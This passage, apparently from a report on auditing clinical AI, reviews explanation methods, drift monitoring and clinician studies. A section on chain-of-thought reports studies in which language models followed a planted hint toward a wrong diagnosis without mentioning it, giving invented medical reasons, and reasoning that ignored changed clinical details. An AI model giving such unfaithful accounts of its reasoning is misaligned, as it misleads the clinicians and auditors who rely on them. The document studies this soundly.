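
| Feature | Effect on the programs | Medical view |
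|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network, or more colours in the lesion | Typically towards melanoma where a program used it | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, most clearly in the competition model | Sound; a specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the program | Debatable; may reflect age or sun exposure, but no established guideline uses them |
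| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | Doubtful; may hint at where on the body the lesion is |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on photographs | Worrying; could be skin tone, shadow or camera settings |
| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the program | Almost certainly undesirable; depends on lighting or the camera |

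Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five programs, so they all relied heavily on a feature dermatologists also use. But they also relied on the skin around the lesion, which often affected their outputs in different ways.

The team then tested one of these features directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and rerunning the programs. Pinker images moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in a clinic's lighting or camera could therefore alter its results even if its patients stayed the same.

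Colour was the only feature the researchers could alter on its own. There was no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network, for example, without changing something else in the image. The evidence for the other features is weaker, because a generated pair usually differs in several ways at once. In the darker-skin result, the counterfactual images can't show whether the programs respond to skin tone itself or to shadow. The difference matters because patients with dark skin may get false alarms if the cause is skin tone, whereas better lighting might help if the cause is shadow.

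Medical plausibility was also a poor guide to accuracy. The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other programs were better at detecting melanoma. None of the programs performed satisfactorily on a test set of biopsied lesions with diverse skin tones, the only one of the three test sets that definitely didn't overlap with any program's training data.

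A counterfactual also doesn't show how a model came to rely on a feature. Roxana Daneshjou, the study's senior author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This is possible, but on the dermoscopic images hair usually pushed the programs away from a melanoma diagnosis. Checking the training set would settle the question, but only the developer can do that.

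An audit like this takes a lot of time and computing. The team had to train ten generators, each of which took between a week and a month on one graphics card. At the pace the paper reports, reviewing all 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. The team also needed the programs' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They extracted these from the two apps' installation files, but other developers refused to share theirs, including the makers of ModelDerm, whose later version was approved for use in Europe. A hospital would probably need a contract that obliges the supplier to run such an audit or allow one.

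Google's StylEx method changes one attribute at a time, which makes each difference easier to interpret. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how researchers first checked that it could find known signs, such as the spokes of a cataract, a sensible precaution for any explanation method. They then found that thicker eyeliner lowered a model's estimate of haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the model was probably using eyeliner as a proxy for sex. In chest X-rays, a model that predicted patients' race seemed to use the position of the collarbones. That position also depends on whether the patient stands or lies in bed for the X-ray, and the proportions of standing and bedside X-rays differed by race in the data. The panel that reviewed the images included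 social scientists as well as clinicians, and a radiologist alone might not have thought of the eyeliner explanation. Lang and Cole-Lewis say that the method generates hypotheses and doesn't establish causes.

### Visual Concept Ranking

Newer models that accept both images and text are harder to explain because their behaviour also depends on the prompt. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests tens of thousands of words to find out which visual concepts affect such a model's answer.

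1. A separate image-and-text model scores how well each word fits each image. The list contains the 20,000 most common English words and some medical terms.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts those scores from the audited model's internal activity. The regression coefficients give a direction in that activity, which stands for the concept.
3. The method calculates how much the log-probability of the answer "malignant" would change if the activity moved slightly in that direction, and averages this over all the images.
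4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the concepts whose average effect differs from zero. With 20,000 words, the p-value must be below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

The threshold in step 4 is probably too easy to pass, though it looks strict. The resampled sets all come from the same images, so running more of them shrinks the p-value without adding evidence. The effect size and a later test with altered images are more informative than the p-value.

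The third step separates this method from simpler, correlational ones, which only check which concepts tend to accompany which answers. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and ignores the side marker. If most X-rays in the auditor's collection with a certain side marker come from patients with pneumonia, a correlational method will wrongly report that the model relies on the marker.

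Janizek and colleagues tested this on images of simple shapes, where they could control what the model learned. In the training images, one feature was positively correlated with the correct label and another was strongly negatively correlated with it. In the test images, the second feature's correlation with the label was positive instead. Visual Concept Ranking identified the true direction of that feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a correlational method. The correlational method did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the correlation had reversed. For the feature whose correlation didn't change, both methods were right at least 98% of the time.

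This result matters because a hospital's images nearly always differ from the training data in some way. But it comes from small open models and coloured shapes, and the method may be less reliable on real scans.

In an earlier test without reversed data, the method's scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features but failed for left versus right and top versus bottom. An auditor who suspected that a model was using a marker in the corner of an X-ray would therefore do better with a heat map.

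#### Ink marks and body sites

The researchers then tested an open model, OpenFlamingo, on skin lesions. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved its accuracy on darker skin but reduced it on lighter skin, a strange problem they had also seen in ChatGPT. The concepts that raised OpenFlamingo's estimate of malignancy included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin. The images that best matched these concepts contained blue and purple ink. Dermatologists often mark lesions this way before a biopsy, so the ink shows that a doctor was already worried.

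The ranking suggested that ink mattered for darker skin with either prompt, but for lighter skin only when the prompt had no worked examples. To test this, the researchers added blue and purple dots to computer-generated pictures of plain skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. An audit of such a model is therefore valid only for the prompt the auditor used, and a hospital that rewrites its prompt should repeat the test.

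A larger version of the model gave lower estimates of malignancy for lesions on the face, neck and scalp. The researchers found the same pattern with generated images, but this comparison is less controlled than the ink test because a picture of a face differs from one of plain skin in many ways. If the effect is real, the model could miss cancers on parts of the body that get a lot of sun.

Several of these labels were wrong or imprecise. The "purpura" images showed ink, and the "hair" images showed scalps. Clinicians therefore have to look at the images before anyone records a hypothesis. On chest X-rays, the concept "wiring" matched pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which are another sign that someone already thought the patient was ill. Janizek and colleagues' evidence for this shortcut is the matching images rather than altered X-rays, so the shortcut remains a suspicion.

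The method needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't provide gradients. Janizek and colleagues worked around this by studying an open model with the same odd behaviour as the commercial one, but the two models could behave alike for different reasons.

### Sparse autoencoders and the chest drain

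Concept methods can find only what is on the word list. A sparse autoencoder starts from the model's internal activity instead. An image model typically represents a scan as several hundred numbers, each of which mixes many things. The autoencoder learns to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features and to rebuild the original numbers from it. Only a few features are active for any one image. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a kidney or a tube.

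In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Ten features preserved 82% to 88% of the models' performance at classifying anatomy. An AI then named the 100 clearest features in each model, and a second run of the same AI had to pick the right name from five options. It succeeded for 83 features in one model and 70 in the other, compared with 20 expected from guessing. No clinician checked the names. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't show that the method can distinguish one disease from another.

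The researchers also ran the method on an untrained model with random weights. The autoencoder could often rebuild that model's activity well too, although the features were little use for classifying anatomy. So a supplier who reports only how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity has not shown that its features mean anything.

Chest drains are a good test of explanation methods because their effect on pneumothorax models is already well known. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its data contained a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains are associated with higher pneumothorax scores even in patients without a pneumothorax, so larger pneumothoraces can't fully explain why models do better when a drain is present.

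Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to find and remove the shortcut automatically. They made it as strong as possible by training a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. In these X-rays, the drain predicted the label as well as the disease did.

Fel and colleagues used an autoencoder to split the activity of a chest X-ray model into 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated the two halves of the training set and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, how likely each was to be a false cue. Claude had no information about which X-rays contained drains, but it described one feature as a drain crossing the chest, and others as ECG leads, text stamped on the image and the image's border. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for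 relying on the suspect features.

They measured accuracy in four groups of 25 test patients, one for each combination of having or not having a pneumothorax and a drain. The original classifier was right 33.3% of the time in its worst group. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that. Reducing the model's reliance on the suspect features changed its errors, which is equivalent to carrying out steps 5 and 6 inside the model.

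The repair is less impressive than the discovery. An accuracy of 56% is barely better than chance, and with 25 patients in a group, its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 73%, so the study is too small to show reliably whether the penalty or balanced data works better. Fel and colleagues also chose their settings using validation patients whose drain status they knew, so a developer without drain labels might do worse.

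Developers can also use a more conventional remedy, which is to mark the disease itself in some of the training images. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports that chest tubes could leave existing algorithms completely unable to detect a pneumothorax in some subgroups. The researchers trained a new algorithm on fewer images but marked the edge of the collapsed lung in some of them. It had an AUC of 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for the older algorithms, and the tubes biased it much less.

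A hospital with no access to the model's internals can still look for this shortcut. It could compare the model's pneumothorax scores on X-rays of the same patients from before and after doctors inserted a drain. The score should fall as the air escapes. If it often rises, the hospital has good reason to paste drains into normal X-rays, or to ask the manufacturer to do so.

### Watching attributions for signs of drift

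Hospitals can also use feature attribution to monitor a deployed model. In the ambulance example, the two inputs contributed 30 and 20 points, or 60% and 40% of the total. A hospital could average these shares over all patients each week and watch for changes. Using shares instead of points prevents a general rise in predicted risk from looking like a change in what the model relies on.

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tried this on past data from the emergency department at Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained a model to predict admission from 40,309 attendances and tested it on later attendances. Its AUC was 0.856 before COVID-19 and 0.826 in the early pandemic.

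Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important to the model's predictions, and the patient's recorded complaint became less important. The hospital's records had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff chose vague complaints such as "unwell adult", which gave the model little information. A test on the inputs could also have detected the surge in "unwell adult" complaints, but the attributions showed that the surge affected the predictions and pointed to record-keeping as a likely reason. Guan and colleagues consider such methods especially useful for finding the root cause of drift.

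For a fixed model, attributions depend only on the inputs, which limits what they can detect.

| Change | Test on inputs | Flag rate | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable the model ignores changes | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two changes in important variables cancel out in the flag rate | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The same kinds of patient start having better outcomes | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

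Attribution monitoring should therefore raise fewer irrelevant alarms than monitoring every input, and should catch some changes that the flag rate hides. It can't detect concept drift, such as the fall in readmissions after a hospital starts home visits. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if performance falls while attributions stay the same, concept drift is the likely cause. This is a useful clue, but the hospital needs outcome data to know that performance has fallen.

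*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) defines an "explanation shift" as a difference between the attributions for training data and for new data, and finds that testing for it is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than testing the inputs or predictions. A hospital could test for this shift with the permutation test used for scores, shuffling patients' attributions between the launch period and the current month.

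It is much less clear that attributions give early warning of failure. Duckworth and colleagues hope that changes in attributions could prompt retraining before performance drops, and the weekly AUC showed no clear fall in the first weeks of the pandemic. But by then, simple counts of patients and complaints had already changed dramatically. Breathing rate also gained importance in December 2019, probably because of flu, but the model's performance remained stable, so an alarm then would have been a false warning of declining performance. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of attribution monitoring had not examined whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or by how much.

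Stable attributions don't prove that a model is safe. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to age and race in US criminal-justice data and reran a model that predicts reoffending. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. Age wasn't among the five most important features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only that list would have had no reason to suspect age.

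A list of top features is a crude summary, and comparing all the attributions might have revealed more. A hospital that monitors attributions should make that comparison separately for each major patient group, and should still count errors by group once outcomes are known.

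## Whether explanation methods help auditors and clinicians find faults

Explanation methods could make clinical AI safer in several ways, and evidence that they work in one way is not evidence that they work in another. It helps to ask three separate questions:

- Does the explanation reflect what the model does?
- Can an auditor use it to find a fault that nobody suspected?
- Can a clinician use it to catch a wrong output?

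A heat map could show exactly which pixels raised a model's score and still be useless to a radiologist with ten seconds to decide whether to believe the result. One that misrepresents the model could, by luck, lead the radiologist to recheck the right part of the lung.

### Whether an explanation reflects the model

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heat map is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output on new images, so an auditor can test whether it is wrong.

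Researchers tested an explanation of an open-source model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope slides. They based the explanation on the developers' analyses, then moved a small window across a slide to reveal one feature at a time and watched how the model's score changed.

| Feature coming into view | Effect predicted by the explanation | Effect observed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glands | Lower risk | Higher risk, often very high |
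| Immune cells | Lower risk | Higher risk in the example shown, lower in many other places |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher risk | Higher risk, very consistently |

The explanation was plausible to a pathologist but wrong about glands and unreliable about immune cells. The test is imperfect because moving the window also pushes other tissue out of view.

The researchers also had GPT-4o describe 132 patches of tissue and use the explanation to guess whether the model had scored each one high or low. The guesses had an AUC of 0.62. A crude explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, worked equally well, and a nonsense one about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55. The clinical detail in the full explanation therefore did not measurably improve the guesses, although GPT-4o may have misread some of the slides.

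### Whether auditors can find a fault they don't suspect

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts by planting one and checking whether anyone notices it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child in the pre-puberty group and trained a model to estimate the stage of bone development. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

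The paper counts a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the group linked to that signal, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%. It compares the two models' heat maps using a similarity score, on which 1 means identical. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods for the tagged hand X-rays.

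| Measure | Heat maps compared | A good method scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | High | 0.65–0.81 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and clean models' maps of an untagged X-ray | Low | 0.35–0.75 |
| False alarm | The faulty and clean models' maps of a tagged X-ray | Low | 0.51–0.68 |

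An auditor who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm the suspicion fairly well. But the heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it: the clean model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding the known tag, but also the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

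The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heat maps of ordinary X-rays don't reveal the fault. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the faulty and clean models' maps did differ. To tell whether such a difference points to a fault, an auditor would also need to know how much two clean models' maps differ.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and asked how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings.

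| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the faulty model. Concept scores, which measure a model's reliance on a named feature, and heat maps both lowered its rating, but only to 3, the middle of the scale, so a hospital might well have used it anyway. Influential training images lowered the clean model's rating as much as the faulty model's. Only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

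The models in this part of the study classified dog breeds, and only about half of the participants had ever trained a model. A radiologist might notice an odd tag on an X-ray sooner, or might overlook it because tags are so familiar. The study also didn't test counterfactual images or Visual Concept Ranking, the methods used in the skin-lesion audits. Those audits found features that nobody had listed in advance, but we don't know how many others they missed, because the researchers hadn't planted the faults.

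#### The reply: the information is there, but people can't see it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity scores. In their toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect heat maps.

Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained a classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then used it to classify each of the other 60 as faulty or clean. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second set, it did about as well with pictures that didn't contain the planted signal, whose heat maps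 would look normal to a person.

So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see that evidence. But a hospital has one model, rather than 200 with known faults. The classifier had also learned from models with the same planted signal, so the fault wasn't entirely unknown. A manufacturer could do something similar by training copies of its own model with the faults it considers most likely, such as reliance on hospital tags or chest drains.

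#### Finding shortcuts compared with repairing them

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) suggests that explanations are more useful for repairing a known fault than for discovering one. Delzer and Bender tested both uses on five kinds of image, including breast cancer tissue from two hospitals whose slides have different colour casts. Most of their training sets were small, and only 1% or 2% of the images in them contradicted the shortcut.

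To discover shortcuts, the researchers used a method that groups similar heat maps, hoping that each group would correspond to one of the model's strategies. The method worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, produced no usable labels when it was a person's gender, and gave mixed results for the medical images. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same.

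In one of the tissue datasets, the method grouped slides by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, instead of by colour cast. The researchers treat this as a distraction. An auditor would want to know about the bar too, although nobody tested whether the model relied on it.

Once the researchers knew which images contained the shortcut, explanation-based repair methods usually beat the others. When colour cast almost perfectly predicted cancer, the original tissue model averaged 55% accuracy across the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The best explanation-based method raised this to 81%, and the best conventional one raised it to 73%. But when the link between colour and cancer was weaker, two of the three explanation-based methods didn't improve accuracy, while a conventional method raised it from 75% to 82%.

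Before relying on an explanation method to find unknown faults, a hospital could ask the manufacturer for a blinded trial of it. The manufacturer would train some copies of the model with a planted shortcut and some without, and reviewers would use the method to try to tell them apart. The clean copies are as necessary as the faulty ones because they show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose reviewers flag 60% of faulty copies and 30% of clean ones, and one in ten models in real use has a serious shortcut. Among 100 models in use, they would flag six of the ten faulty ones and 27 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing what to test next, but reviewers would miss four faulty models.

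### Whether clinicians catch more wrong outputs

Auditors can spend weeks studying an explanation, but clinicians see it only briefly, while deciding about a patient. A randomised trial in 13 US states in 2022 and early 2023 tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Its 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

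Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
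| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, about a fifth (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The recovery wasn't statistically significant, but a useful benefit can't be ruled out. The trial also can't show that explanations helped clinicians notice the bias, because accuracy was about 1.5 points higher with explanations even when the model was working normally.

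Based on these figures, the AI without explanations would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way (2.9 / 14.2). With explanations, the threshold would be about 33% (4.4 / 13.5). Both estimates are uncertain and come from written cases, where a clinician can't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

#### Later studies

Newer evidence mostly supports the trial's pessimistic result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations usually improved understanding (25 of the 33 studies that measured it) and trust (24 of 33). Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI got wrong. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

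In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong outputs. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this kind of problem the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can make people trust the advice more.

Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians think again. One deliberately slowed them down, and the other presented contrasting arguments. Ud Din and colleagues also report that explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts tended to do better than heat maps. They rate about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians, so these findings are tentative.

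Two of the stronger studies tested whether heat maps add anything to the AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI and 88.5% with the AI and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In a live emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses. Because the AI didn't visibly influence these doctors, the second study can't show whether heat maps help to catch errors.

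Explanations can sometimes help people correct a wrong first answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, some participants switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, apparently because it made them reconsider. Clinicians might do the same, but they are more confident in their first reading and have less time.

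Explanations meant to help clinicians find an AI's faults may have to overcome a very strong tendency to follow its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in an ordinary clinic.

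#### Why average accuracy can mislead

Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported better decisions with explanations. Decisions can improve overall even if clinicians catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and explanations make clinicians more willing to accept its answers. For simplicity, assume that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one.

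| 1,000 hypothetical cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 900 | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Final decisions correct | 760 (76%) | 830 (83%) |

With explanations, accuracy rises by seven points, but the number of errors caught falls by half. A hospital might still prefer to use explanations, but it shouldn't describe them as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

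*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision to measure the safeguard. The hospital can then count how often a wrong AI result turns a correct decision into an incorrect one, with and without explanations. This comparison needs more cases than most studies have had. If wrong results overturn 30% of correct decisions without explanations, a study would need about 290 readings in each group where the clinician was first correct and the AI was wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%.

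### Whether a language model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heat map. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A clinician may take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test whether the record is accurate by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the reasoning change with it.

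Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. In one experiment, they added a line to the questions saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. The other two almost never did, and instead gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

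A model may follow an explicit hint because it treats the hint as an instruction, so following it isn't surprising. The model's failure to mention the hint is better evidence that its written reasoning can leave out the main cause of an answer. Clinical notes often contain similar hints because clinicians write down the diagnosis they already suspect.

A second experiment in the paper is less convincing. The models had to quote the parts of the question that supported each step of their reasoning, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them properly could lose one and still get the answer right.

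Removing the quoted evidence slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so it must have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The paper nevertheless concludes that removal helped more often than it hurt. It compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

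Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' reasoning text as well as their answers. They changed clinical details in questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In 72.9% of these edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they corrupted the reasoning text or told the models to answer without it.

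Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. It is worrying, though, that the reasoning so often ignored the new detail. This result mostly concerns small or older models, some of which answered barely half of the questions correctly. The 72.9% figure excludes the three commercial models tested, because the researchers couldn't see their reasoning.

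Newer reasoning models may disclose what influenced their answers more often, but not consistently. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, and a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how much the model disclosed.

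Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning can be faithful if it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sums up the sceptical position, while a reply listed among its references argues that such reasoning can be faithful. The reply has a point, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. But an incomplete explanation is a serious problem for an audit if it omits what changed the answer.

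The model's stated reasoning is still worth reading as an argument, because a clinician can check whether the patient has the symptoms it lists and whether they support the diagnosis. These checks don't show that the model relied on those symptoms, or that different symptoms would have changed its output.

A hospital can test whether a clinician's suspected diagnosis influences a model's answers without access to the model's internals. It could take 100 old cases, remove the suspected diagnosis from each, and compare the model's answers with those for the original notes. It should also run the original notes twice, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the answer changes in 20 cases when the diagnosis is removed and in five when the same notes are run again. The suspected diagnosis then probably affected about 15 answers. If the model's reasoning for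 the original notes rarely mentions that diagnosis, the hospital shouldn't accept the reasoning as evidence of an independent opinion.

### Explanations in NHS safety documents

The NHS has two clinical safety standards for software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither defines what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should go into these documents. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations at five points:

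1. When identifying hazards, overall feature attributions go into the hazard log.
2. During validation, explanations of individual cases show whether the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians check whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case summarises the findings and links them to each risk.
5. After release, staff watch for changes in the explanations.

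The proposal is practical because it creates no new documents, and it would oblige someone to ask what a model relies on. Its only worked example is a simulated sepsis model. Shapley values show the model relying heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so the safety team records a risk of missing unusual cases. After retraining, the attributions look more balanced, and the team files them as evidence that the model has improved.

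The first half of the example is a good use of explanations, but the second half isn't. More balanced attributions don't show that the retrained model detects more of the unusual cases. To find out, the team would have to measure sensitivity in those patients before and after retraining.

Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" but also as core safety evidence instead of supplementary material, which is hard to reconcile. The framework also accepts summaries of a language model's chain of thought as evidence of how the model reached its output. The experiments with hints and edited questions give good reason to doubt that evidence.

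Other papers put validation first. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients, how it performs on outcomes that matter and what happens when it is wrong. None of the seven is about whether the tool explains its output. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* takes the middle position that explanations should have to show a measurable benefit in real clinical work.

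The clinician studies favour relying on validation rather than explanations. A hospital has no good reason to accept weaker performance data because a product comes with heat maps, or to assume that the heat maps will help staff catch the product's mistakes.

But validation can fail too if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In Delzer and Bender's experiment, the tissue model with the strongest colour shortcut scored 99% on validation images that had the same link between colour and cancer, but 55% on a balanced test set. Testing at another hospital might have exposed the problem, but only if the link was different there. An explanation could have given the auditor a reason to look for such a hospital, or to repeat the test with the colours changed.

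A safety team can therefore use explanations to decide what to test, and require a measurement before closing the entry in the hazard log.

| Claim in the safety file | Explanation that might prompt it | Evidence needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies too much on white cell count | High Shapley values for that input | Change the count in stored records and measure the change in alerts |
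| The model no longer misses unusual sepsis cases | More balanced attributions after retraining | Sensitivity in those patients before and after retraining |
| Clinicians can recognise wrong alerts | Clinicians rate the explanations as clear | Share of wrong alerts they reject with and without explanations |
| The assistant used the patient's test results | Its written reasoning cites them | Alter the results and check whether the advice changes appropriately |

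## Investigating an anomalous result and reporting it to manufacturers and regulators

When an audit, an alarm or a worried clinician turns up an anomalous result, the hospital has to find out what went wrong and who else it affected. The work goes in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Confirm that the result really is anomalous.
3. Find its extent.
4. Trace the cause.
5. Judge whether it harmed anyone.
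6. Choose a response, from closer monitoring to switching the tool off.

If patients may be in danger, the hospital should restrict or suspend the tool at once and investigate afterwards. It also can't wait until step 6 to report to the manufacturer and the regulator, because some legal deadlines are as short as two days.

### Preserving the evidence

Evidence about software disappears quickly. The supplier may update the model overnight, and the platform may delete its raw data after a month. A hospital that rolls back a faulty version before saving its outputs may never learn why it failed.

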